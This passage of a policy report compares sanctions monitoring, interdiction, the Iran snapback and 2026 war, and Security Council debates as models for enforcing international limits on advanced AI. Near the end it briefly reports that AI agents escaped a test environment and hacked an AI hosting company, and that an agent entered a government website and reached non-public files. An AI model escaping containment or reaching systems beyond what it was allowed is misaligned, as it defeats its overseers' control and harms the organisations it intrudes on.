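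One clear advantage of leaving the UN is that China and Russia cannot keep awkward findings out of the MSMT's public reports. They could do so under the old UN panel because they had members on it, as 38 North's *The New Face of North Korean Sanctions Monitoring* (2025) explains. 38 North also worried that the eleven states might go easy on China to protect their trade. The MSMT's third report does not bear this out, since it names China as the largest host of North Korean workers and gives it a chapter.

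The team's evidence is harder to check than the panel's was. Its most important claims about the arms trade rest on information from an unnamed "MSMT participating state". MSMT's *Unlawful Military Cooperation including Arms Transfers between North Korea and Russia* (2025) does include an outside estimate from the Open Source Centre, a research group, which calculated that Russian ships had carried 4.2 to 5.8 million munitions. That is well below 9 million despite covering a longer period, but it also covers fewer types of ammunition. The difference hardly matters here because either figure would be a huge violation, but a similar one could matter a great deal in a dispute over whether an AI developer had passed a compute threshold, an amount of calculation above which rules apply.

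Estimates of the number of North Korean workers overseas also vary widely. The Korea Times' *N. Korea denounces sanctions report as 'illegal,' calls overseas labor 'legitimate'* (2026) gives only the highest, "around 100,000", which is nearly three times the lowest.

The lack of a mandate is most visible in how other governments treat the team. Aaron Arnold, a sanctions specialist at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London, predicted in RUSI's *New body to monitor North Korea sanctions enforcement faces doubts about legitimacy* (2024) that the team would lack credibility with the states most exposed to North Korean smuggling. 38 North expected neutral governments to ignore the team's questions, because enforcement costs money and cooperating could look like taking the West's side against China and Russia. It expected multinational companies to take the team more seriously, since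 they could lose access to Western banks. In August 2026, Security Council Report found that some Council members still doubted the team's authority. The team's supporters could give it more credibility by adding members from other regions, but it has consisted only of the United States and its allies since it began.

The MSMT tries to compensate by letting countries respond before it publishes. It notified 35 governments about North Korean workers on their territory before releasing its third report, and it printed the replies that contained new information. The same procedure would be sensible for any coalition that accuses companies in neutral countries of helping an AI project, though it also alerts people who might want to move the evidence.

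The team cannot order anything, so its members have to act on its findings themselves. In October 2026 the European Union, Australia and the United States imposed new sanctions that "build on" its reports, according to Global Affairs Canada's *Joint Statement on Democratic People’s Republic of Korea (DPRK) Sanctions* (2026). The EU sanctioned three people and four organisations. Ten other European states, including Norway, Serbia and Ukraine, adopted the same measures, according to The Brussels Times' *European unity tightens as non-EU nations back sanctions on North Korea* (2026). These governments had sanctioned North Koreans for years before the team existed, so it is hard to say how many of the new listings resulted from the team's work.

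### How the Proliferation Security Initiative works

In December 2002 Spanish marines boarded the *So San*, a ship with a North Korean crew and no flag, in the Arabian Sea. They found 15 Scud missiles under sacks of cement. Yemen said it had bought them. The boarding was lawful because the ship appeared to have no nationality. But no law barred North Korea from selling missiles to Yemen, so the United States let the ship deliver them.

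President George W. Bush announced the Proliferation Security Initiative in Kraków the following May, and eleven states published its Statement of Interdiction Principles in September 2003. States that endorse the statement commit to interdicting, alone or together, weapons of mass destruction, missiles and related materials going to or from states and groups "of proliferation concern". They also commit to sharing information quickly, strengthening their own laws where necessary, and taking specific steps such as searching suspect ships in their ports and seriously considering other states' requests to board ships under their flag. These commitments apply only as far as national and international law permit.

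The last condition is the important one, because the PSI creates no new power to stop anything. An interdiction has to go roughly as follows:

1. An intelligence service learns that a particular ship or aircraft is carrying suspect goods.
2. Officials work out which states have authority over it. On the high seas this is normally the flag state alone. In a port it is the port state, and an aircraft needs permission to cross a country's airspace.
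3. They ask one of those states to search the cargo, or to let somebody else search it.
4. That state decides, under its own law, whether to agree.
5. If the searchers find the goods, the state can keep them only if its law provides a reason to. Otherwise it faces the problem of the *So San* again.

Security Council Resolution 1540 (2004) helped with the last step by requiring all states to have laws against the trade in such weapons.

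The United States has tried to speed up the third and fourth steps by signing ship-boarding agreements with eleven flag states. They include Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands, which have the world's largest ship registries because foreign owners find them cheap and convenient. Under the Liberian agreement of 2004, American officers may board a ship if Liberia does not answer a request within two hours. The flag state has the first claim to jurisdiction over the ship and its cargo. The agreements are formally reciprocal, so Liberia may also ask to board American ships.

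The PSI has no treaty, secretariat, budget or formal membership. About twenty states meet as a group of operational experts, and others join exercises. John Bolton, who helped design it while an American official, liked to call it an activity rather than an organisation.

### Why a hundred states joined and two large ones did not

More than a hundred states have endorsed the principles, mainly because endorsement requires so little of them. A government sends a diplomatic note and keeps the right to refuse every request. In return, it gains some goodwill in Washington and may receive training for its customs officers. Many endorsers have probably never interdicted a shipment.

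Joining was risky for a few countries. South Korea stayed out for six years to avoid provoking the North, then endorsed the interdiction principles the day after the North's second nuclear test in May 2009. North Korea called this a declaration of war and said it no longer considered itself bound by the 1953 armistice. It did not attack over the decision, but few other endorsers had to consider the possibility of an attack.

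China says it shares the aim of stopping proliferation but doubts that interdictions will stay within international law. It also does not want to help the American navy search ships near its coast. India has nuclear weapons and never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so it worries that states could one day use the same principles against its own trade. It is also reluctant to join an arrangement whose core members wrote the rules without it. Indian governments have also faced domestic parties that opposed closer military ties with the United States.

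India refused to join the PSI even though it took the danger seriously. In 1999, four years before the PSI existed, Indian customs officers seized missile parts from a North Korean ship at the port of Kandla.

### What the Initiative stopped

American officials' favourite example is the *BBC China*, a German-owned ship carrying centrifuge parts for Libya's secret nuclear weapons programme in October 2003. A Malaysian factory had made the parts for the smuggling network of the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan. American and British intelligence had followed the parts, which travelled through Dubai. After the ship left the Suez Canal, the German government asked its owner to send it to the Italian port of Taranto, where officials removed the containers. Two months later Libya renounced its weapons programmes.

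People disagree about whether the PSI deserves credit for the seizure. John Wolf, then the assistant secretary of state for non-proliferation, later said that the operation was separate from the PSI. The investigation of Khan's network had begun years earlier, and the United States could have asked Germany and Italy for help without any statement of principles. The effect on Libya is also disputed, because Gaddafi's government had approached Britain about its weapons in March 2003, seven months before the seizure. At most, the episode shows that this kind of cooperation works when the intelligence is precise and the ship's owner is willing. Even then, one container of parts stayed on board and reached Libya in 2004.

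The PSI has a better claim to success in a case from 2011. An American destroyer intercepted the *Light*, a Belize-flagged ship suspected of carrying missile technology to Myanmar. Belize had a boarding agreement with the United States and consented to a search. The North Korean captain refused to let the Americans board, and they did not force their way on, but after several days under surveillance the ship returned home. The boarding agreement probably helped, although nobody outside North Korea ever saw the cargo.

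Other claims are difficult to assess because governments keep nearly all the details secret. US Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice said in 2005 that the United States and its partners had cooperated on 11 successful efforts in nine months. American auditors complained in 2008 that the agencies involved had no good way to measure their results. The PSI has probably made some interdictions faster, especially where officials already knew whom to call, but there is little public evidence that it has stopped many shipments that would otherwise have got through.

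### From missiles to AI chips

In principle, customs officers can stop AI chips on their way from the factory to the data centre. In one respect this is easier than stopping missiles. North Korea makes its own missiles and wants to sell them, whereas one company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes most of the most advanced AI chips, and their best-known designer, Nvidia, is American. A coalition that includes Taiwan and the United States can use the companies' sales records to trace where a shipment went missing. It would have fewer records to use if the target could buy from Chinese makers such as Huawei.

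In other respects, intercepting AI chips is harder. Meta trained a large model in 2024 on about 16,000 Nvidia chips, which would fill 2,000 servers weighing about 130 kilograms each. Two or three large cargo aircraft could carry all 260 tonnes, but smugglers would divide the servers among many smaller consignments. A server with banned chips looks much like any other and gives off no radiation for port detectors to find. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Such a wide range suggests that the authorities do not know how many chips they are missing.

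North Korea's weapons suggest that it is hard to keep electronics out of a sanctioned country. Investigators examined a North Korean missile that landed in Ukraine and found many components from American and allied companies. According to The Diplomat, three-quarters of the parts with date codes were made between 2021 and 2023, long after the sanctions began. Those were mostly ordinary parts that many shops sell. Advanced AI chips should be easier to track because there are fewer sellers and each chip costs tens of thousands of dollars. But a project could still accumulate enough of them over time, because each chip that gets through can work for years.

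A coalition trying to intercept AI chips would also face the legal problem of the *So San*. AI chips are ordinary goods in most countries, so port officials might have no legal grounds to hold a shipment. The PSI's principles cover weapons of mass destruction, missiles and related materials, but not AI chips. The coalition would need transit states to change their laws, as Malaysia did in July 2025 when it began to require permits for exporting or trans-shipping American AI chips. Ship-boarding agreements would help less than they do with missiles, because valuable electronics usually travel by air. Agreements with airports and freight companies in a few trading hubs would probably be more useful.

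Interdiction doesn't help when the important things don't travel through ports. A model's weights, the numbers that training produces, are stored as a computer file. For a model with a trillion parameters, that file might be two terabytes, small enough to fit on a portable drive or send over a fast office connection in under five hours. A developer can also rent chips in another country instead of importing them. Only that country's government or the company running the data centre is in a good position to notice.

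North Korea has already made a similar change in how it earns money. According to the US State Department, North Korean hackers stole more than $2 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025 (Global Sanctions, *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report*, 2026). That is at least two and a half times what the MSMT estimates the country's workers abroad earned that year, and no ship or customs officer could have intercepted any of it.

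## Iran from the first sanctions to the 2026 war

Over twenty years, outside powers have tried inspections, sanctions, a negotiated limit, air strikes and war to keep Iran from building a nuclear weapon. Iran says it has never wanted one. The dispute has lasted so long partly because the centrifuges that enrich uranium to about 4 percent for a power station can also enrich it to 90 percent for a bomb. Governments could therefore agree on what Iran had built and still disagree about its purpose, as they might with a large AI training run.

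International support for coercing Iran shrank as the measures became more severe. All fifteen members of the Security Council voted for the first sanctions in December 2006. The United States and Israel launched the 2026 war alone, and when the United States asked for warships that March, its main allies held back.

### The referral and the UN sanctions

In August 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the model for some proposed AI agencies, then established that Iran had concealed enrichment work for about 18 years. The agency's 35-member board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement in September 2005. On 4 February 2006 the board voted 27 to 3, with 5 abstentions, to report the case to the Security Council. Cuba, Syria and Venezuela voted against.

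No state has a veto on the IAEA's board, but the Western powers wanted Russian and Chinese votes there because they would need both countries in the Council. In return they agreed that the Council would take no action until the board had met again in March. It also helped that the evidence came from the IAEA, which had been right about Iraq in 2003 when American intelligence was wrong.

The Council passed six resolutions over the next four years.

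| Resolution | Vote | Main content | What Russia and China kept out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1696 (July 2006) | 14 to 1 (Qatar) | Demanded that Iran stop enriching uranium | Any sanctions without a further decision |
| 1737 (December 2006) | 15 to 0 | Banned nuclear and missile supplies, froze assets | Russia's reactor project, a travel ban |
| 1747 (March 2007) | 15 to 0 | Banned Iranian arms exports | A ban on selling Iran heavy weapons |
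| 1803 (March 2008) | 14 to 0, Indonesia abstaining | Travel bans, cargo inspections | Asset freezes on two large Iranian banks |
| 1835 (September 2008) | 15 to 0 | Repeated the earlier demands | New sanctions |
| 1929 (June 2010) | 12 to 2, with 1 abstention | Banned heavy weapons sales, created a panel of experts | The oil and gas trade, boarding ships without the flag state's consent |

Russia was building Iran's first nuclear power station, at Bushehr, and Resolution 1737 exempted the equipment and fuel for it. This was defensible because Russia would supply the fuel and take it back after use, but the exemption also protected a contract worth about $1 billion. China bought roughly a tenth of its imported oil from Iran, and none of the resolutions restricted that trade. In May 2010, less than three weeks before the vote on Resolution 1929, the United States lifted its own sanctions on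 Russia's state arms exporter, which looks like a concession to win Russia's vote.

Brazil and Turkey cast the two votes against Resolution 1929. In May they had persuaded Iran to send 1,200 kilograms of low-enriched uranium abroad in exchange for fuel for a research reactor. The Western powers dismissed the deal, partly because Iran had enriched much more uranium since they first proposed such a swap, and pressed ahead with sanctions. Brazil and Turkey did not want an Iranian bomb either, but they had put their reputations behind the deal. Lebanon, whose government included Iran's ally Hezbollah, abstained.

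European and American sanctions hurt Iran more than the UN's did. In 2012 the European Union stopped buying Iranian oil, and the United States threatened to cut off foreign banks that handled payments for it. Iran's oil exports fell by more than half. European governments could present their embargo as building on the Security Council's Resolution 1929, so the weaker UN sanctions helped willing states justify stronger ones.

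### How snapback reversed the veto

In July 2015 Iran agreed with six powers and the EU to limit its enrichment in return for relief from sanctions. The agreement is called the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA). Western governments worried that if Iran cheated after the sanctions had ended, Russia or China would veto new ones. Resolution 2231, which the Security Council adopted unanimously, dealt with this through the procedure known as snapback. UN News (2025) sets out its main steps:

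1. A participant in the JCPOA notifies the Council of what it considers "significant non-performance" by another.
2. The Council has 30 days to vote on a draft resolution that would continue the sanctions relief. If no member proposes one, the Council's president must.
3. If the Council adopts the draft, the relief continues.
4. If the Council does not adopt it, the old sanctions return automatically when the 30 days end.

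A permanent member of the UN Security Council can normally use its veto to protect a country from sanctions, because the Council must agree before imposing them. Under Resolution 2231, sanctions on Iran would return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, so a permanent member could use its veto to bring them back but not to stop them. Russia and China accepted this partly because the procedure would expire with the rest of the resolution on 18 October 2025.

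The United States was the first to try to use snapback, in August 2020. It had left the JCPOA two years earlier but argued that it still counted as a participant because Resolution 2231 named it as one. Thirteen of the other fourteen Council members objected, including Britain and France, and the Council's president declined to act on the notification. Washington declared the sanctions restored, but almost no other country applied them.

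Snapback might be attractive to states negotiating limits on AI, since a country that joined could not rely on an ally's veto to block sanctions if it later broke the rules. However, snapback can only restore sanctions that the Security Council has already adopted, and it has adopted none on AI. The enforcing states would first have to win Council votes like those they won on Iran between 2006 and 2010.

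### Strikes, then sanctions, in 2025

After the American withdrawal, Iran gradually exceeded the JCPOA's limits. By June 2025 it had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further. The IAEA's board again found Iran in breach on 12 June. Israel began bombing the next day, and on 22 June American aircraft struck the nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. The US Mission to the United Nations' *Letter dated 27 June 2025 from the Chargé d’affaires a.i* (2025) called the American strikes collective self-defence and said they had advanced US interests "in eliminating Iran’s nuclear programme".

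The strikes damaged the sites but also left the enforcing states largely unable to monitor the programme. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA, whose inspectors could no longer account for the enriched uranium. In September 2026 Britain's ambassador told the Council that Iran had given inspectors no access to nuclear sites since the strikes, according to The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026). A coalition that bombed a data centre could likewise lose track of the model if the developer had already copied it elsewhere.

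Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback on 28 August 2025. They were running out of time, because the procedure would expire in seven weeks and Russia would take over the Council's presidency in October. They offered to extend the deadline by six months if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its uranium and resumed talks with the United States, but the two sides reached no agreement.

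On 19 September the draft to continue sanctions relief received four of the nine votes it needed, so it would have failed even without opposition from the permanent members. A week later Russia and China proposed a six-month delay, which failed by nine votes to four with two abstentions. Only Algeria and Pakistan voted with them, according to the United Nations (2025) meeting record. The Star's *Russian and Chinese push to delay return of Iran sanctions fails* (2025) reported that the sanctions were due to return at 8 p.m. New York time on 27 September.

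### Who recognised the return of the sanctions?

Russia and China refused to recognise the snapback. They argued that the three European countries had broken the JCPOA themselves by failing to deliver its economic benefits, had not followed its dispute procedure, and so had no right to use snapback. In their view, all UN sanctions on Iran ended for good on 18 October 2025. The Europeans had the better case, because Resolution 2231 requires only that a participant believe there has been a serious breach, and they, unlike the United States, had never left the agreement.

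The European Union and Britain restored their sanctions within days, and Japan and New Zealand also reimposed theirs. Turkey, which had voted against Resolution 1929 in 2010, also froze the assets of listed people and organisations. China went on buying most of Iran's oil, which greatly reduced the pressure on Iran. These purchases did not violate the restored resolutions, which had never banned the oil trade.

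Snapback restored the prohibitions but could not make the Council enforce them. The resolutions rely on a sanctions committee and a panel of experts like the one that monitored North Korea. Every Council member sits on the committee, and its decisions need consensus. In March 2026 Russia and China tried to stop the Council from discussing the committee. They could not veto that procedural question, and lost by eleven votes to two with two abstentions, according to The Express Tribune (2026). But by September the committee still had no chair and could do no work. Russia and China had also rejected all eight experts whom the UN Secretariat had proposed for the panel, diplomats told The National (*Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring*, 2026).

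On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the second time. After the first referral, in 2006, the Council imposed sanctions in less than eleven months. Eight days after the second, Russia and China vetoed a one-year extension of the mandate of the panel, which had no members, although eleven Council members supported the extension.

As with North Korea, the veto ended only the monitoring, and the sanctions remain in force for the states that accept them. But the permanent members disagree about whether there are any sanctions on Iran to monitor, whereas Russia never claimed that North Korea's had expired.

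### The war of 2026 and the case for it

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began bombing Iran. Oman had just mediated a third round of indirect US-Iranian talks, and negotiators were preparing for more in Vienna, according to the United Nations' *Iran Strikes Could Trigger Wider Conflict in Middle East*. The first attacks reportedly hit about 20 cities. Israeli sources said the attacks had killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and Iranian media said a strike on a girls' school had killed at least 85 people. Iran fired on Israel and on American bases in the Gulf states, and declared the Strait of Hormuz closed to "hostile" shipping. About a fifth of the world's oil had passed through the strait before the war.

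The United States did not ask the Council to authorise the war. It set out its legal case ten days after the bombing began, in the US Mission to the United Nations' *Letter dated 10 March 2026 from the Permanent Representative* (2026). It claimed to be defending itself, and to be defending Israel collectively, under Article 51 of the UN Charter. The letter combines several arguments:

- The new campaign was the latest stage of an armed conflict that was already under way in June 2025.
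- Iran and the armed groups it supports had attacked Americans for decades, so any judgement of how imminent the threat was had to take that history into account.
- Iran was building up its missiles to shield the reconstruction of its nuclear programme.
- Diplomacy had failed because Iran would not negotiate in good faith.

Most of these arguments concern a hostile government that was becoming more dangerous, and the letter identifies no attack that Iran was about to launch. President Trump's report to Congress, catalogued by the Reiss Center on Law and Security, uses similar reasoning and describes the threat as having become "untenable". Claiming that the conflict was continuing would avoid the need for a new armed attack, but the claim fits badly with eight months in which the two governments mostly stopped fighting and were negotiating. The letter also lists free passage through Hormuz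 as an aim of the war, although Iran closed the strait only after the bombing began. A lawyer who had helped draft such letters for the US government criticised this one in Just Security's *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War*.

A government that wanted to strike an AI project would probably have to rely on the same kind of case. The reception of the American letter suggests that few allies would join on that basis.

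### What the Council did

At the Council's emergency meeting on 28 February, the European members criticised Iran without endorsing the strikes. Britain's representative stressed that his country had played no part in them. Russia's representative brought up the weapons that the United States had claimed to find in Iraq in 2003. China, Colombia and Pakistan objected to the attack, while Bahrain, speaking for the Gulf monarchies, condemned Iran for its strikes on them. The Arab League's observer condemned Iran too, but pointed out that Israel claimed to be preventing an Iranian bomb while refusing to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty or open its own nuclear facilities to inspectors.

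On 11 March the Council adopted Resolution 2817 by thirteen votes to none, with two abstentions. The resolution condemned Iran's attacks on the Gulf states and Jordan but did not mention the American and Israeli bombing. Verfassungsblog's *Condemning the Counterstrike Without the Cause* (2026) criticises this omission, arguing that nobody can judge whether a use of force is lawful without considering the force that came before it. The vote showed how much sympathy Iran had lost by attacking its neighbours, but it did not give the United States a mandate.

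The Gulf states then sought a Security Council resolution on the Strait of Hormuz. Bahrain's first draft would have authorised force to protect shipping, but the sponsors removed that authority in the hope that Russia and China would abstain, according to Al-Monitor's *Russia, China veto UN resolution on reopening Strait of Hormuz* (2026) and Lederer and Amiri (2026), in *Russia and China veto watered-down UN resolution*. The final text only encouraged interested states to coordinate defensive efforts such as escorts. Russia and China still vetoed it on 7 April. Eleven members voted in favour, and Colombia and Pakistan abstained.

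The two countries had obvious reasons to protect Iran, but they also had grounds to complain that the text could permit more force. American warships would have provided many of the escorts, and the United States was bombing Iran at the time. Even a purely defensive text would have helped one side in the war. Bahrain might have had a better chance if it had proposed the escorts before the fighting began or after it ended.

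### The request for ships

In mid-March President Trump called on other countries to send warships to reopen the strait. He named China, France, Japan, South Korea and Britain in a social media post, then told reporters he was "demanding" that countries dependent on Gulf oil protect their own supply. The table gives six allies' replies, as Fox News and Arab News reported them, and what each ally did later.

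| Country | Reply in March 2026 | Reasons it gave | What it did later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Germany | No military part | Not a matter for NATO; would need a new legal framework and parliament's approval | Supported a post-war mission and sent minehunting vessels to the region |
| Spain | No ships | An "illegal war" without clear objectives | Did not sign the statement supporting the post-war mission |
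| Japan | No decision to send escorts | "Legally speaking, this is very difficult" | Signed the statement |
| Australia | No ship | Had not received a request; was already helping to defend the United Arab Emirates | Signed the statement |
| Britain | No commitment | Would not "be drawn into the wider war"; not a NATO mission | Co-led the post-war mission |
| France | No ships | Not a party to the war; doubted that the United States and Israel had the same goals | Co-led the post-war mission |

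In May, Canada and the other supporters of the post-war mission said it would be independent and strictly defensive, would respect international law, and would begin only when it was safe. Greece would contribute only to an existing EU mission in the Red Sea, and Italy saw no current naval mission that it could extend to the strait.

The way Trump asked did not help. He said that Washington had contacted seven countries but would not name them, and Germany's government did not know whether it had received a formal request. In 1990, by contrast, James Baker had travelled to meet foreign ministers. Trump said he was asking some allies partly "because I want to find out how they react". He offered no side payments in public, and threatened to delay a visit to Beijing if China did not help.

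European governments also resented having had no say in starting the war. Ynet's *Europe resists US push for Hormuz patrol without a stable Iran ceasefire* (2026), summarising Politico's reporting, links their wariness to not being consulted beforehand. An adviser to President Macron called it a situation that the Europeans "had not chosen".

### Stated reasons and likely motives

Some of the reasons explain less than they seem to. Germany had sent troops to Afghanistan despite the limits of NATO's scope, and Chancellor Friedrich Merz could have sought parliament's approval for a separate mission if he had wanted to join. Japanese law made joining difficult but not impossible. When Prime Minister Shinzo Abe loosened the limits on the use of force in 2015, his favourite example of what the new law would allow was clearing mines from the Strait of Hormuz. To use that law, Prime Minister Sanae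 Takaichi would have had to declare that the strait's closure threatened Japan's survival, and to defend helping a country that had started the war. She had good reason not to try, given public opposition.

Spain's objection was probably sincere, or at least consistent. It called the war illegal in March and still did not sign when the others endorsed a post-war mission in May. That position also had support at home, so it is hard to separate conviction from domestic politics.

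British policy on the use of its bases is some evidence that legal arguments mattered. Prime Minister Keir Starmer at first refused to let the United States use British bases freely for strikes on Iran. After Iran attacked American allies in the Gulf, Britain authorised operations from its bases as self-defence, according to Ynet's *US, UK weigh 40-nation naval force to secure Strait of Hormuz* (2026). By then Britain had a better legal argument, but Gulf partners also needed protection and Washington was angry. In a letter published in Eghtesad Online's *Iran rejects UK’s self-defense excuse for complicity with US* (2026), Iran answered that even this limited help would amount to aggression.

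Fear of attack is a simpler explanation for much of the reluctance. Iran had already fired on neighbours that hosted American bases, and an escort ship in a strait about 34 kilometres wide would be an easy target. Germany, Britain and France later sent ships to the region for use after the war, which fits fear of attack better than an objection to naval missions as such. This doesn't rule out the other reasons, since a government that regards a war as unlawful and badly planned will also be less willing to risk its sailors in it.

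### A mission that waits for peace

Britain and France began organising their own mission in April, during a ceasefire that Pakistan had brokered. On 12 May they brought together representatives of 38 countries. The UK government's *Joint statement on the Multinational Military Mission for the Strait of Hormuz* (2026) now has 28 signatories, who declared "political support" for a mission to clear mines and reassure merchant shipping. The mission would start only in "a permissive environment" and stay separate from any other military campaign. The signatories reserved their right to national caveats and parliamentary votes.

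Some states committed real resources to the mission to secure the Strait of Hormuz. Schuler (2026) reported in *UK Leads 40-Nation Defensive Mission to Secure Strait of Hormuz* that Britain had pledged a destroyer, fighter jets, mine-hunting drones and £115 million in new money. France sent two minehunters, two frigates and a patrol aircraft. The mission seemed close after the United States and Iran reached an interim accord in June. On 6 July, The National reported in *UK and France to launch mission to secure Strait of Hormuz* (2026) that Western officials expected an announcement "within days", but fighting resumed on 8 July.

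Even without that, the mission would have struggled because Iran opposed it. The Maritime Executive's *European Naval Coalition for Hormuz Disappears Without a Trace* explains that the plan also depended on permission from Iran and Oman to work in their waters. Iran's deputy foreign minister warned France and Britain to leave the strait's security to the states on its shores. Oman had agreed to work with the two countries on safe navigation in its own waters but regarded mine clearance as Iran's responsibility under the June accord.

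In late July US Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth separately asked Britain and France to help lead a defensive patrol under overall American leadership, and officials discussed inviting as many as 40 countries to a conference in London. The United States had just paused nearly two weeks of renewed bombing. *Allies shrug as US pushes for Strait of Hormuz patrol* (McLeary and Webber, 2026) reports that European governments wanted a lasting ceasefire before they would join, and attributes their cool response partly to months of American insults. The new British defence secretary, Wes Streeting, supported the idea, but the officials McLeary and Webber spoke to expected no quick progress.

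The main difference between the American and European plans was that Washington wanted partners to send ships while Iran was still threatening shipping, whereas the Europeans offered to help once it had stopped. Insurers and shipowners would want someone to check for mines even after a peace agreement. That makes it a little unfair to call a naval force badly misconceived because it deploys only when it need not fight, as The Maritime Executive notes some commentators would. But such a mission cannot force Iran to do anything, so its 28 signatories were not agreeing to enforcement.

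The mission had still not begun by December 2026. Hilotin's *Europe's Navy Eyes Hormuz* quotes a French admiral as saying in October that his country's mine-clearing forces were "ready to go now". According to the Iranian site Javan Online, the Foreign Office minister Stephen Doughty told parliament on 1 December that the mission needed suitable conditions and that Britain was concentrating on diplomacy.

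Meanwhile, the United States escorts ships itself and blockades Iranian ports. Its military command says more than 4,000 commercial vessels have crossed under its protection. International Business Times' *Strait of Hormuz Still Choked as US Destroys Iranian Mine-Laying Drone* also cites a tracking service that counted 5.4 crossings a day in late November, against 84.8 before the crisis. Both figures can be right if many escorted ships turn off the transponders the service relies on. Traffic is well below normal on either measure. Attackers or mines hit 17 tankers in November.

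### Why dependence on Gulf oil was not enough

The main allies did not join the American operation, although Trump had assumed that countries that needed the oil would fight for it. Japan gets more than 90 percent of its crude from the Middle East, and South Korea about 70 percent. Europe depends less on Gulf oil but pays the world price, which was about $117 a barrel in late October.

Free riding partly explains why some governments have not joined the American escorts. The oil those escorts bring out lowers prices for everyone, including countries that sent no ships. But free riding cannot be the whole explanation, because Britain, France and Germany have paid for months to keep ships and crews ready for a mission that has not started.

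Importers also had reason to think that joining could worsen their position. Iran requires ships to obtain permits and threatens those that cross without them, so a country that sent a warship might lose whatever access it could negotiate. Takaichi told parliament that Japan was still talking to Iran to reduce the tension. For the importers, a settlement would restore the oil supply more reliably than escorts could, and several blamed the American campaign for the closure. Similarly, a country that supplies chips might badly want a dangerous AI project stopped but think that an attack would make an accident or retaliation more likely.

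The same allies were more willing to defend a partner than to join the operation in the strait. Australia sent aircraft to the United Arab Emirates, where many Australians live. The Jewish Chronicle's *Miliband heads to Turkey for talks on Hormuz and Saudi Arabia* reports that in October Britain provided fighter jets to shoot down drones and missiles that Yemen's Houthi movement, an ally of Iran, was firing at Saudi Arabia. Both governments were helping a country under attack, with its consent, and did not need a Council vote.

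## What governments have said about AI in the Security Council

By December 2026 the Security Council had held at least five formal meetings on artificial intelligence, but it had not found that any AI project threatened the peace. Many governments want international rules for the most advanced systems. The United States, whose companies lead in building these systems, rejects international control. China calls for cooperation but objects to the technology restrictions that enforcement would probably rely on.

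### From the first meeting to the warnings of 2026

Britain called the Council's first meeting on AI, held on 18 July 2023. UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked for a global watchdog, according to Deccan Herald's *UN officials urge regulation of artificial intelligence*. China's ambassador said AI must not become a "runaway horse" and that people should be able to pause it at critical moments. The American speaker warned against governments using AI to censor or repress people. Russia doubted that the Council was the right place to discuss AI, and Brazil preferred the General Assembly, where every country has a seat.

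The United States chaired the second meeting, in December 2024. According to the United Nations transcript, Secretary of State Antony Blinken called for "rules of the road" and a collective response, though his first examples, promises by American companies and a G7 code of conduct for developers, were voluntary. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, told members there was no evidence that current AI posed an existential risk. He said future superintelligent systems would stay under human control.

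Nine months later, Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, told the Council nearly the opposite. He warned that AI could end up permanently outside anyone's control, according to the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025). He added that countries that distrust each other would need technical ways to check any agreement. The country that holds the Council's presidency has a large say in who briefs it, so members' view of the danger can depend on which country that is. The General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025, partly to give all governments the same evidence. The panel published a brief on loss of control in September 2026, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026).

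France convened the meeting of 23 September 2026 after a series of AI incidents that summer. In July, agents built by the American company OpenAI had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The heads of both companies spoke at the meeting, along with Bengio and Dario Amodei, chief executive of OpenAI's rival Anthropic. Amodei proposed narrow agreements that every state could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and common standards for testing models, according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026).

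The debate of 24 November 2026, which Latvia's president chaired, was mainly about technology in war and peacekeeping. Guterres called there for common baselines for the most advanced systems and for "credible and independent oversight", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). ETV Bharat's *At UNSC Meet, India Flags Risks Of AI Misuse In Conflicts* (2026) reports that India, which spoke as a guest, warned about misuse by terrorists and stressed respect for sovereignty. A government could support everything India asked for and still oppose outside inspection of a training run.

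### Why the United States rejects international control

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the September 2026 meeting that the United States "totally rejects" any globalist control of superintelligence, the Trump administration's word for the most advanced AI. He took much the same position in the Council a year earlier.

Kratsios argued that each country's elected representatives should regulate AI for their own people (Yeni Şafak's *US 'totally rejects' globalist controls on superintelligence at UN*). He also said that governments cannot govern a technology they do not understand, so UN bodies should share good practice and help countries build expertise (The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*). President Trump had given a further reason the day before, when he told the General Assembly that the United States was ahead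 of China "by a lot" and would stay ahead (The Times of Israel's *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*).

The point about expertise is fair, and the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired* (2026) also lists poor access to technical advice among the Council's weaknesses. But a lack of expertise is a better reason to hire experts than to leave each country to regulate alone. The argument about elected representatives is weaker when harm crosses borders, since Australians, for example, do not elect the Congress that would regulate OpenAI. On the day Kratsios spoke, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told reporters that an OpenAI agent had got into an Australian government website in June and reached non-public files.

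Kratsios was objecting to limits on American developers. Washington might still be willing to coerce someone else's project, since it already restricts the sale of advanced AI chips to China. If the United States led an action on those terms, other governments would notice that it was enforcing a rule it did not accept for itself.

The American position has also changed before. Blinken treated shared rules as desirable, though he never offered to put American laboratories under international inspectors. A later administration might return to that view, or a serious accident might change the current administration's.

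### What China means by cooperation

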